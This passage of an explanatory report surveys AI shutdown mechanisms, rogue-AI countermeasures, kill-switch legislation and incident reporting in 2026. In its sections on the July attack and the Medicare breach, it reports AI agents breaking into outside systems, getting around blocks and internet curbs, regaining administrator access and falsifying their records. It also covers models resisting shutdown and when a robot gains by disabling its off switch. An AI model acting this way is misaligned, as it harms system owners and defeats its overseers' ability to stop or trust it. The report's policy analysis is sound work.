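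Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, who include Russell, looked for a positive reason to keep it working. Their robot wants whatever is good for its owner but isn't sure what that is. Suppose it is considering throwing out a pile of old papers. There is a 0.6 chance that the owner would be glad, which is worth +10, and a 0.4 chance that the owner needs the papers, which is worth −10. The robot has three options:

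- Throw the papers out without asking. This is worth (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 on average.
- Switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- Announce the plan and let the owner switch it off. An owner who never makes mistakes will allow the plan if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so this is worth (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot of this kind never gains by disabling its off switch if its owner is perfectly rational, because such an owner will use the switch only when the robot's plan is a mistake.

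Real owners make mistakes. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

Deferring beats acting alone only while e, the owner's chance of being wrong, is below 0.4, which is also the robot's own chance of being wrong. A robot that was 95 per cent sure of its plan would get 9 by acting and 9.5 − 10e by deferring, so it would defer only to an owner who was wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. The more confident the robot is, the more reliable its owner has to be for it to defer. Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

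### Objections to the off-switch game

The most serious objection is that nobody knows how to give the robot the goal it starts with. It cares only about what is good for its owner and treats the owner's decision as evidence of what that is. A robot that only valued empty desks would learn nothing useful by asking. The game therefore describes a robot worth trying to build, but developers would have to solve much of the alignment problem to build it. The theorem also applies loosely at best to today's language models, because developers train them on examples and scores without programming in an explicit estimate of what the user wants.

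The robot's deference may also fade. In the model, its incentive to keep the off switch falls to zero as it becomes certain of its owner's preferences, and a capable system would learn those quickly. Losing the incentive would do no harm if the robot had learned correctly, but a robot that was confident and wrong would be the hardest to stop. Developers could keep the robot permanently unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot with more uncertainty than its evidence justifies is less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from.

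"The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges that, in its model, pressing the switch is the only way the owner can tell the robot anything. If the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, find out what it wanted to know, and then decide for itself.

They also make a simple assumption about human error, that people rarely make mistakes when the stakes are high. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls such assumptions unrealistic and works out what the robot would do for any pattern of belief and error, which depends on only five statistics. The kind of error can matter as much as the rate. Suppose the nervous owner of the papers always stops a bad plan but also stops 70 per cent of good ones. Deferring is then worth only 0.6 × 0.3 × 10 = 1.8, so the robot would do better to act alone, even though this owner would never let it do any harm.

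In the shutdown experiments described earlier, the models tested stopped resisting when given clearer instructions, which is encouraging for present systems. But institutions can't rely on a stronger system to cooperate, so they also need controls that work without its cooperation.

### What people can switch off

Stopping an AI system involves layers of control, since no single button does it. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes these layers, which range from halting one agent to cutting off the computers it needs. Each layer stops more than the one before, and a mistake in using it affects more people.

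| What people stop | What may continue | Who suffers if it was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| One task | Other copies of the agent, and programs it has already started | One user |
| The agent's credentials | The agent itself, and any access nobody knew it had | One organisation |
| The model | Copies outside the developer's servers | Every customer of the model |
| A server or data centre | Copies on other machines | Everyone who uses those machines |

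Even the smallest shutdown step needs some care. If an agent is moving a clinic's appointments from one database to another, stopping it halfway may leave some appointments in neither. Lifts pose a similar problem, so designers have them reach a floor before shutting down.

Revoking an agent's passwords and access keys often works better than targeting the agent itself, because a program that can't log in can't do much. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt a request, a session, an agent or a whole company account and then block the credentials. The company says the order holds "even if the agent tries to evade it", though this is its claim about its own product. In July, Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents by blocking credentials, without knowing whose agents they were. But stopping an agent doesn't remove what it leaves behind, such as the material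 that later agents at OpenAI used on 19 July.

Withdrawing a model stops every agent that runs on it, provided all the copies are on servers the developer controls. Shutdown could also be built into the hardware. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid licence. Unlike ordinary chips, they would stop by default unless somebody renewed the licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but would need hardening against sophisticated attacks, and that the countries with access to such chips would have to coordinate. Whoever issued the licences could also shut down other countries' computers, which gives those countries a reason to refuse.

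### OpenAI's plan for automatic shutdown

OpenAI wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", and it told two House Democrats, Greg Casar and Doris Matsui, on 2 September that its engineers were building them, according to The Next Web (2026). For now, staff make the decision. OpenAI aims to alert them within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting a possible problem, and they then have 30 minutes to dismiss the alert before they are expected to pause the activity.

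If both steps take their full time, the agent can keep acting for an hour, which allows 3,600 actions at one per second. An automatic procedure would remove most of that wait, but it would also remove the person who might have recognised a false alarm.

It would also not stop an attack that monitoring fails to detect. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, it missed 20 of them in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

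Lawmakers have had to take much of this on trust. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* reports that Casar had requested the log of the July attack, that OpenAI left it out, and that he called the omission "deeply concerning".

### Did developers stop in 2026?

A shutdown mechanism is of little use if nobody is willing to use it. OpenAI had a chance to stop its tests in June but did not, though its record since then is better.

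Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in August that it had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, along with much of its research on cyberattacks and on its new model, Astra, until that work could meet a tougher security standard. It restarted the large run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra began reaching customers six days later.

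In September, after an agent in training reached an outside service, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026). It said it would resume training once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition. Hong has since tested a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so OpenAI must have resumed at least some of this work.

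After breaches by its own models, Anthropic halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

These cases show that developers will interrupt valuable work for days or weeks, even while racing each other. But the pauses mostly affected training and testing, which customers don't see, and each company decided for itself when to stop and resume. OpenAI's earlier pause of its model for very long tasks ended with more evidence than most. Before restoring access, OpenAI wrote new tests based on what had gone wrong and strengthened the model.

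A company's own rules may not settle when it must stop, either, particularly if it won't say whether it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's safety framework calls for stricter safeguards at a "critical" level of cyber ability. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes the founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, who thought a plain reading of the framework put the July models at that level. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's question about whether they had reached it.

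### When copies exist elsewhere

A developer can delete its own copy of a model's weights, but not copies that thieves have stolen or thousands of people have downloaded. It also cannot revoke the credentials of an agent running on somebody else's machine. Shutting the system down then requires finding the other copies.

A single missed copy of a system could start making more, so investigators would need to find them all. Suppose there are ten copies and investigators have a 90 per cent chance of finding each one. If the searches are independent, the chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. With 100 copies, the chance of finding them all is about 1 in 38,000.

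Running a large model takes a lot of specialised hardware, most of which is in data centres with owners and electricity bills, and this makes the model harder to hide. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) write in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that finding and switching off a rogue system is technically fairly simple if it has spread only to a few data centres. If it is running on personal computers or a network of hijacked machines, they write, tracking it down could be "effectively impossible".

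Barnett and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares also work, and most of their paper concerns a planned halt to dangerous AI development. An appendix covers emergencies, for which they suggest four kinds of measure:

- Find the hardware on which the rogue system is running, for example through its internet address.
- Slow its spread. Cloud providers, banks and websites for hiring freelancers could check that their customers are real people, and governments could ask the public not to cooperate with it.
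- As a last resort, shut down parts of the electrical grid, disable electronics over a wide area or use cyber weapons.
- Fit circuit breakers to stock markets, power grids and supply chains, so that a failure in one part doesn't bring down the rest.

Circuit breakers seem the easiest to recommend. Stock exchanges already halt trading after sharp falls, and such mechanisms help regardless of what caused the failure. Identity checks would probably slow a rogue system, but everyone else would lose some privacy every day for an emergency that might never come. Barnett and colleagues don't know whether the last-resort measures would work. One of these, a blackout, would also stop refrigerators, water pumps and hospital equipment, quite possibly before it stopped a data centre with its own generators.

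Barnett and colleagues think that authorities could use existing technology to track shipments of AI chips, inspect data centres and install kill switches there. They place controls built into the chips themselves in their lowest category of readiness, for ideas without a working prototype, and so are less optimistic than the think tank that proposed licensed chips. They also admit that the measures they propose would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

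### RAND's three global options

Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, considers the worst case in more detail in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025). He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and is about to cause a catastrophe. He looks only at options with global reach that the United States could carry out quickly and alone.

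#### An electromagnetic pulse

A nuclear weapon detonated high above the Earth produces a pulse that can damage electronics on the ground. The pulse is strong over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the mainland United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150:

(10% × 150,000,000 km²) ÷ 100,000 km² = 150

The detonations would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere needs to recover after each one. Even then, the computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding cuts the strength of the pulse tenfold, and data centres may well offer similar protection. The power grid would be more vulnerable, so people could lose electricity and communications while the AI kept running on protected machines. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the launch for an attack and fire back.

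#### Shutting down the internet

Shutting down the internet would aim to stop the AI from spreading and its copies from coordinating. The internet was designed to have few central points of control. The most promising one is the system that translates website names into numerical addresses, because it depends on 12 organisations, nine of them based in the United States. But other computers keep copies of its records, so most names would continue to work for about a day after a shutdown. An AI could also use the numerical addresses directly, since names exist for the convenience of people, as Vermeer points out.

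Cutting the internet's physical connections would be more thorough but much harder. The internet has over 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, as well as satellites and private lines. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some groups of cables could disrupt most traffic but would not stop it entirely.

Shutting down the internet would badly disrupt finance, public safety and traffic control, which all rely on it. The AI would also remain on every machine it had already reached, and people would have to remove it without the internet to coordinate the work.

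#### Using other AI systems

Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power that the rogue system needs. "Hunter/killer" AI would find the rogue system and delete it. Vermeer thinks these are more likely to work than the other two options, partly because a hunter could use whole data centres while the rogue system had to find machines wherever it could. But both are speculative, and a hunter with enough freedom to defeat the rogue system might also be difficult to control. A kill switch in the vermin would help people remove them afterward, but the rogue AI might discover it and use it first.

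Vermeer concludes that none of the existing tools is likely to be reliable, so planning and prevention matter more. His conclusion applies to a narrow and extreme case. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a cluster of data centres, which he says would probably be better wherever people can identify the targets. This is a reason to act while there are still only a few sites to switch off.

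### The AI Kill Switch Act

The main U.S. proposal to make shutdown a legal duty is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917). Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. The details here come from a draft dated 13 July on Lieu's website, so the introduced version may differ in places.

The draft covers AI systems developed using more than $100 million worth of computing power. It applies to a company that offers such technology to others and, together with its affiliates, earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. It exempts systems offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

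Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. They would also have 15 days to report a "covered incident" after learning of it. That means any of the following:

- The system sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
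- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the draft calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Under the draft bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order could range from suspending one account to a full shutdown, in proportion to the incident. Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm", but the draft allows an order only after an incident has occurred. Sabotage or concealment counts as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

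The company would have to obey the order while it appealed. It would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the request would be denied if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. It could also go to a federal appeals court. It would have to preserve the model's weights and records so that a shutdown didn't destroy the evidence.

Roll Call's *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports maximum penalties of $2 million a day for lacking the required controls and $20 million a day for disobeying an order. The larger penalty is nearly 15 times the daily revenue of a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but about 15 per cent of daily revenue for one with $50 billion a year. A very large developer could therefore afford to disobey for a while.

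According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026), the July version of the rival FRONTIER Act would instead make the government justify its order at a fast hearing if the developer asked for one. The penalty would be up to $10 million per violation per day, and deliberate violations would be crimes.

The AI Kill Switch Act went to the House Committee on Homeland Security. If it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse.

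### Why the Act might have missed the July attack

The draft of the bill is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced that it had been breached. News reports link the bill to OpenAI's disclosure that its agents had carried out the attack. The attack may explain the bill's timing and the attention it received, but it does not explain the draft's wording, which does not match the attack well.

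The draft doesn't count anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The July agents were taking a structured test when they attacked. A lawyer could argue that the exclusion stopped applying once the agents left the test, since the draft says red-teaming happens in a controlled environment. OpenAI could reply that the draft doesn't limit "other structured testing" to controlled environments.

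The revenue rule creates a second doubt about whether the Act applies. OpenAI easily qualifies if "such technology" means a company's AI systems in general. But if the phrase means a particular model, the unreleased research model behind most of the attack would not qualify, because it earned nothing. Nor would GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in 2026, because it had no revenue in the previous calendar year. On that reading, the Act would exempt every new model until at least the January after its release.

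Some exclusion is reasonable because researchers deliberately provoke models into resisting shutdown, and a developer that had to report every such result might run fewer tests. Congress could keep the exclusion but end it as soon as a test affects anyone who hasn't agreed to take part. It could also apply the revenue rule to the company as a whole and state that internal models are covered. Some of these changes might not need Congress, because the draft lets Homeland Security update which companies and technologies are covered. Roll Call reports that the department's cybersecurity agency would also decide which incidents count.

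### The European Commission's power

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to require a company to withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model from the EU market, The Next Web reports.

If the Commission ordered a model withdrawn from the market, Europeans would lose access, but the developer could keep running it for customers elsewhere and for its own research. A recall also can't retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The July research model was never on the market, so the power to withdraw models from the market would have been the wrong tool for it too.

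Unlike Homeland Security, the Commission already has the power to act. The threat of losing European customers could persuade a developer to fix a model everywhere, if those customers are worth more than the repair costs.

### A mistaken shutdown or a late one

Using any of these powers by mistake can do harm. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports concern about how a government shutdown order would affect businesses that depend on the model. The harm could be greater if an ambulance service uses the model to send out crews.

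Suppose such a service gets an alert that its AI dispatcher may be misbehaving. In the earlier example of two-stage monitoring, about 1 alert in 12 was real. With invented figures, an hour without the dispatcher does $6 million of harm, and leaving a truly rogue dispatcher on for another hour does $60 million. The average cost of waiting an hour to investigate is

$60 million ÷ 12 = $5 million

Waiting is slightly better than shutting down. But if the service has trained staff and paper maps ready, an hour without AI might cause only $1 million of harm, and the service should switch the dispatcher off at once. Waiting also looks much worse if the harm could be irreversible.

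A good backup limits the damage from a false alarm, which makes it reasonable to act on weaker evidence, and so sooner. The draft Kill Switch Act partly recognises this. It would require Homeland Security to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and gentler steps, such as slowing a system down or moving its work to a backup or an earlier version. But an earlier version is a poor backup if it shares the fault, and a backup can't be relied on if nobody has tested it.

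Attackers could also exploit an easy shutdown. Anyone who wanted to stop the ambulances could try to trigger the alarm, so the most drastic steps should need confirmation from a second source. Confirmation takes time, and officials may not know who is behind an attack. In RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and working out who was responsible emerged as a key need.

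The ambulance service can prepare for that delay by switching off its AI dispatcher for an hour every few months, at a quiet time and with extra staff on duty. It would learn how much an outage disrupts its work and whether its crews could still find their way.

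## Incident reporting and emergency response

An ambulance service can practise switching off its AI dispatcher, but it can't respond to a fault that only the developer knows about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about the breach by 12 August, but the Australian government didn't hear about it until September. The breach seems to have hurt nobody, so it is a useful test of how institutions respond after detecting a rogue system, until operations return to normal.

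### From detection to recovery

After somebody notices a possible incident, people have to do seven things:

1. Report it to someone with the authority to act.
2. Confirm that it happened and that an AI system caused it.
3. Classify it by severity, so that a leaked spreadsheet and a failing power grid get different responses.
4. Decide what to do, which is much quicker if everyone already knows who decides.
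5. Contain the system, for example by revoking its credentials.
6. Inform others it may affect, including the public.
7. Investigate the cause and change whatever allowed it.

Responders may need to contain an AI system before they have confirmed that anything is wrong, just as people leave a building when the fire alarm rings and look for the fire afterward.

The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found gaps throughout this sequence. According to the report, governments and developers share no definition of loss of control and have no clear threshold for when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Officials would therefore have to argue about whether they faced an emergency while it was getting worse. The report recommends that developers write and practise escalation procedures,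 and that governments consider making incident reports compulsory.

China has added AI to its existing emergency system. Its 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Guidelines from a Chinese standards committee set four levels of severity and four phases: prevention, early warning, response and recovery. But China's rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. Zhang and colleagues recommend that developers commit in advance to safety measures that take effect when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. They compare these measures to fire-resistant building codes, as opposed to fire escapes. AI needs both kinds of protection, since the incidents of 2026 happened at companies that already had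 safety policies.

### Adversarial and accidental loss of control

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on emergency preparation and considers only incidents in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. If control cannot be regained, no response plan can help, so the useful work has to be done beforehand, such as giving power stations physical shutdown controls that only people can operate.

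Gruetzemacher divides the extremely costly incidents into two types. In an adversarial loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against the people trying to control it. In an accidental one, people lose control because of how systems and institutions interact. For example, agents at several banks might react to one another faster than anyone could intervene. The distinction depends on how the system behaves, so he would call an incident adversarial even if the developer had built a power-seeking system unintentionally.

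Accidents and adversaries need different responses. A circuit breaker, such as a stock exchange's trading halt, stops activity automatically and is easy to reset. This suits an accident, where nothing is working to defeat the halt, but an adversary could wait for the reset. For adversaries, Gruetzemacher recommends a series of increasingly severe measures, each kept in place until people verify that the threat is gone.

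He also defines three classes of severity, according to how much disruption the response would justify.

| Class | Disruption it justifies | If adversarial | If accidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most, one data centre | Watch the system more closely and isolate it | Use automatic kill switches and require human approval |
| 1 | Significant limits on critical infrastructure | Cut off networks and computing power | Order emergency shutdowns and split up national networks |
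| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Cut power and production, despite catastrophic side effects | Shut systems down in several countries at once |

After containing an incident, responders have to remove the threat before they lift the restrictions, or the incident may start again. In July, for example, some of OpenAI's agents regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind.

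This scheme requires responders to know which type of incident they face, but Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification outside his framework. Researchers need many controlled runs to distinguish a confused model from one with a stable goal, and nobody can do that in the first hour of an emergency. A sensible default would be to stop the system as quickly as a circuit breaker would, then treat it as an adversary when restarting it. False alarms would then cause longer interruptions.

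### How serious was the Medicare breach?

The Medicare breach belongs in Class 0. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, calling the impact "relatively minor". The government took one old portal offline, and no other infrastructure had to shut down.

It is harder to say whether the incident was adversarial or accidental. Gruetzemacher calls mild adversarial cases "nuisance rogue", such as a system that resists shutdown but isn't capable enough to be hard to contain. He calls mild accidental cases "sub-LOC" (LOC is loss of control), where oversight has partly failed but people have a straightforward way to regain full control. The second label fits better because there is no sign that the agent resisted OpenAI. But the agent did work around the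 portal's blocks, which is hard to describe as an accident of how institutions interact. The framework has no obvious category for an agent that acts against a website's owner but not against its own developer.

The threshold for reporting an incident should be far below the threshold for emergency action. The breach was, strictly speaking, too mild for a framework about catastrophes, and it didn't justify cutting off electricity, but it still warrants a report. Similarly, an airline wouldn't ground its fleet over one loose panel, but its engineers would want to know about it.

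### What developers have to report

California sets its reporting threshold high. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone accesses, changes or takes a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.
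- Loss of control of a model causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to tell California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. They must also report incidents that arise from internal use, and each report must state whether internal use was involved. Incidents during testing must be reported too, except for deception in an evaluation designed to provoke it. A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

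New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, gives large developers 72 hours to report safety incidents to the state. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes it as similar to California's law, so it too may well not cover a harmless breach during a test.

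The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and a voluntary Code of Practice gives them one way to comply. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Code's deadlines include two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. The Code usefully covers breaches that injure nobody, but it is built around models that companies put on the European market, so it is doubtful that it applies to an internal research model.

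| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury, catastrophe or dangerous deception of the developer | Safety incidents | Serious incidents, including cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours | Two days, five days or longer, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | State authorities | AI Office |
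| Internal use and testing | Both count, with an exception for provoked deception | Probably treated much as in California | Doubtful for models never on the market |

### The Medicare timeline

Documents that the Australian government released on 23 November, at a senator's request, show which steps took up the time. The dates in this table come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in Australian time.

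| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs the portal, see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline | 88 |
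| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the commonly quoted delay, counted from 18 June to 10 September. That count uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The delay was 83 days if both dates are in the same country's time.

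Reporting deadlines run from discovery, so none of these rules would have shortened the first 54 days. Only better monitoring could have done that. A reporting law could have saved at most the other 29 days, about a third of the delay. The next table assumes that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and that each rule applied to it.

| Rule | Latest date for a report | Days saved | Would the breach count? |
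|---|---|---|---|
| California, 15 days | 27 August | 14 | Almost certainly not, because nobody was hurt |
| EU Code, five days | 17 August | 24 | Perhaps, as a serious cybersecurity breach |
| New York, 72 hours | 15 August | 26 | Doubtful, and the law was not yet in effect |

Even these savings are overstated, because the reports would have gone to authorities in California, the EU or New York, not Australia. SB 53 lets California's officials pass a report to the federal government and state agencies, but doesn't mention foreign governments. It also keeps these reports out of public records, so Australians could not have found one there. To protect Australia in this case, a law would have had to require OpenAI to tell the portal's owner directly.

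OpenAI said it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. A company should check before it tells a government that its own agent broke in. But a first notice can be two sentences long, with corrections to follow, and SB 53 allows developers to amend their reports. OpenAI published a voluntary reporting framework on 16 September that puts cases involving third parties on a "Slow Track", with a first public notice as soon as possible. Delaying public notice makes sense when other attackers could use the flaw, but the system's owner needs to know at once because only the owner can repair it.

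Australia also lost time because its staff checked the inbox once a day and the inbox attracted hoaxes. The email arrived early on a Thursday. Nobody had told the country's AI Safety Institute by that Saturday, when someone in the minister's office asked whether the institute was involved. The portal stayed online until the following Tuesday evening. A published contact who answers at any hour would have prevented much of this delay at little cost.

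The official handling the breach also wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about it without mutual consent. Such an agreement could protect an investigation, but it would also let two embarrassed organisations decide when the public found out.

#### Proposals to widen reporting

An expert panel convened by California's governor recommended in November that developers report more kinds of incidents within 48 hours (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Under that deadline, the developer would have had to report the Medicare breach by 14 August. The recommendations need new legislation.

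According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, OpenAI also wants the state to require monitoring of models in training or testing for conduct that could get past a third party's security and expose its confidential information. Such monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before discovery, which a deadline can't do, but the requirement wouldn't oblige anyone to tell the victim. Lau and colleagues report that the reworked FRONTIER Act in Congress would expand incident reporting nationally.

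### What AI could learn from air-accident investigators

After a plane crash, international rules call for an investigation whose only purpose is to prevent future crashes. The country where the plane crashed normally leads it, and the countries that designed, built and operated the plane may take part. If these rules had applied to the Medicare breach, Australia would have led the investigation, with American officials taking part and OpenAI supplying the records.

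Investigators of this kind don't assign blame, and American law keeps the conclusions of federal crash investigators out of lawsuits for damages. California's lawsuit against OpenAI does seek to assign blame. The state's attorney general attributes the July attack to "an internal culture at OpenAI" that puts growth ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). A lawsuit can punish a company and force it to change, which a safety investigator can't. But keeping the two processes separate helps, because people speak more freely to a body that can't punish them, which is why pilots report near misses to one.

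AI has no such investigator yet. California's proposals would have the Office of Emergency Services investigate after every emergency shutdown order and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. These investigations would miss any incident that ends without an order, including the Medicare breach. A new caucus in the House of Representatives plans to assess AI incidents using its members' contacts in industry and intelligence. Those contacts could help inform Congress quickly, but they can't compel a company to hand over its logs.

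AI incidents are harder to detect, investigate and learn from than airliner crashes. A crash is obvious, but OpenAI needed a review of billions of agent runs to find the Medicare breach. Agents in the July attack also falsified some of their own records, which pilots can't do with a flight recorder. Because an aircraft type stays in service for decades, a lesson from one crash protects passengers for years. A developer may replace a model within months, and investigators may not know whether its successor has the same fault. They would need the power to make developers preserve the model and its records and let them run experiments on it. The July investigators could not run such experiments.

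### What AI could learn from nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether countries are diverting nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors use scales, seals and cameras to check a country's stocks against what it has declared. For plutonium, they aim to notice if about 8 kilograms go missing, roughly enough for one bomb.

Nuclear material accounting works because stolen plutonium leaves a shortfall, but a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original in place. AI inspectors would do better to count chips, which are physical objects that only a few companies make. A company can use the same chips to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions, so inspectors would also need to know how the chips were being used.

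Nuclear accidents are a closer parallel to the Medicare breach. In 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected fallout from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident. Later that year, governments agreed on a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly if an accident's radiation could cross their borders. An equivalent for AI would cover incidents in which an agent enters systems abroad. It would also need to require companies to report these incidents to their governments, so that governments can warn each other.

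### The channel between the United States and China

The closest the United States and China have come to such an arrangement is a channel for AI incidents, which the United States announced on 25 September 2026 after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to hold regular talks, with the next exchange due by November. So far, the public evidence consists of announcements and includes no case of one country warning the other.

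Suppose an American developer's AI agents break into a Chinese power company. Chinese officials would see an attack from American computers and might suspect the US government. A quick explanation from the US government could prevent retaliation, but China might not believe it, because a government that had ordered the attack could say the same thing. The US would need to offer evidence, such as the agents' logs, and help with stopping them. Both countries would also have to agree beforehand on what counts as an incident and who receives these messages. They could borrow the principle in the EU's Code that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

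### Banning superintelligence

Better incident reporting won't satisfy anyone who thinks the first serious failure could be irreversible. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would bar the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

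The bill's criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. Existing models have already done the first two, although none is agreed to be superintelligent. The ban could therefore cover models that people use today if meeting one criterion were enough. If a system had to meet them all, a developer might avoid the ban by making sure its model could be switched off. The ban would then at least encourage developers to build models that people can shut down.

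The bill has little chance of becoming law soon. AP reports that Trump has resisted anything that could slow an industry he considers vital to global competition and the stock market. Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even with every Democrat's support, the ban could need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

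#### How inspectors could verify a ban

An American ban would not stop developers elsewhere, so its supporters would eventually need a treaty, and a treaty would need inspectors. Their task would be easiest if training a superintelligence took enormous computing power. Suppose a treaty forbade training runs above 10²⁶ operations, the level at which SB 53 begins to call a model "frontier", and that one chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Reaching the limit would take

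10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of chip time

or about 2.9 million days on a single chip. With 100,000 chips, that is 29 days, and with 1,000 chips it is almost eight years. A site with 100,000 chips uses as much electricity as a small city, so it would be hard to hide. But an inspector who visited every three months could miss the whole run, so the site would need continuous monitoring.

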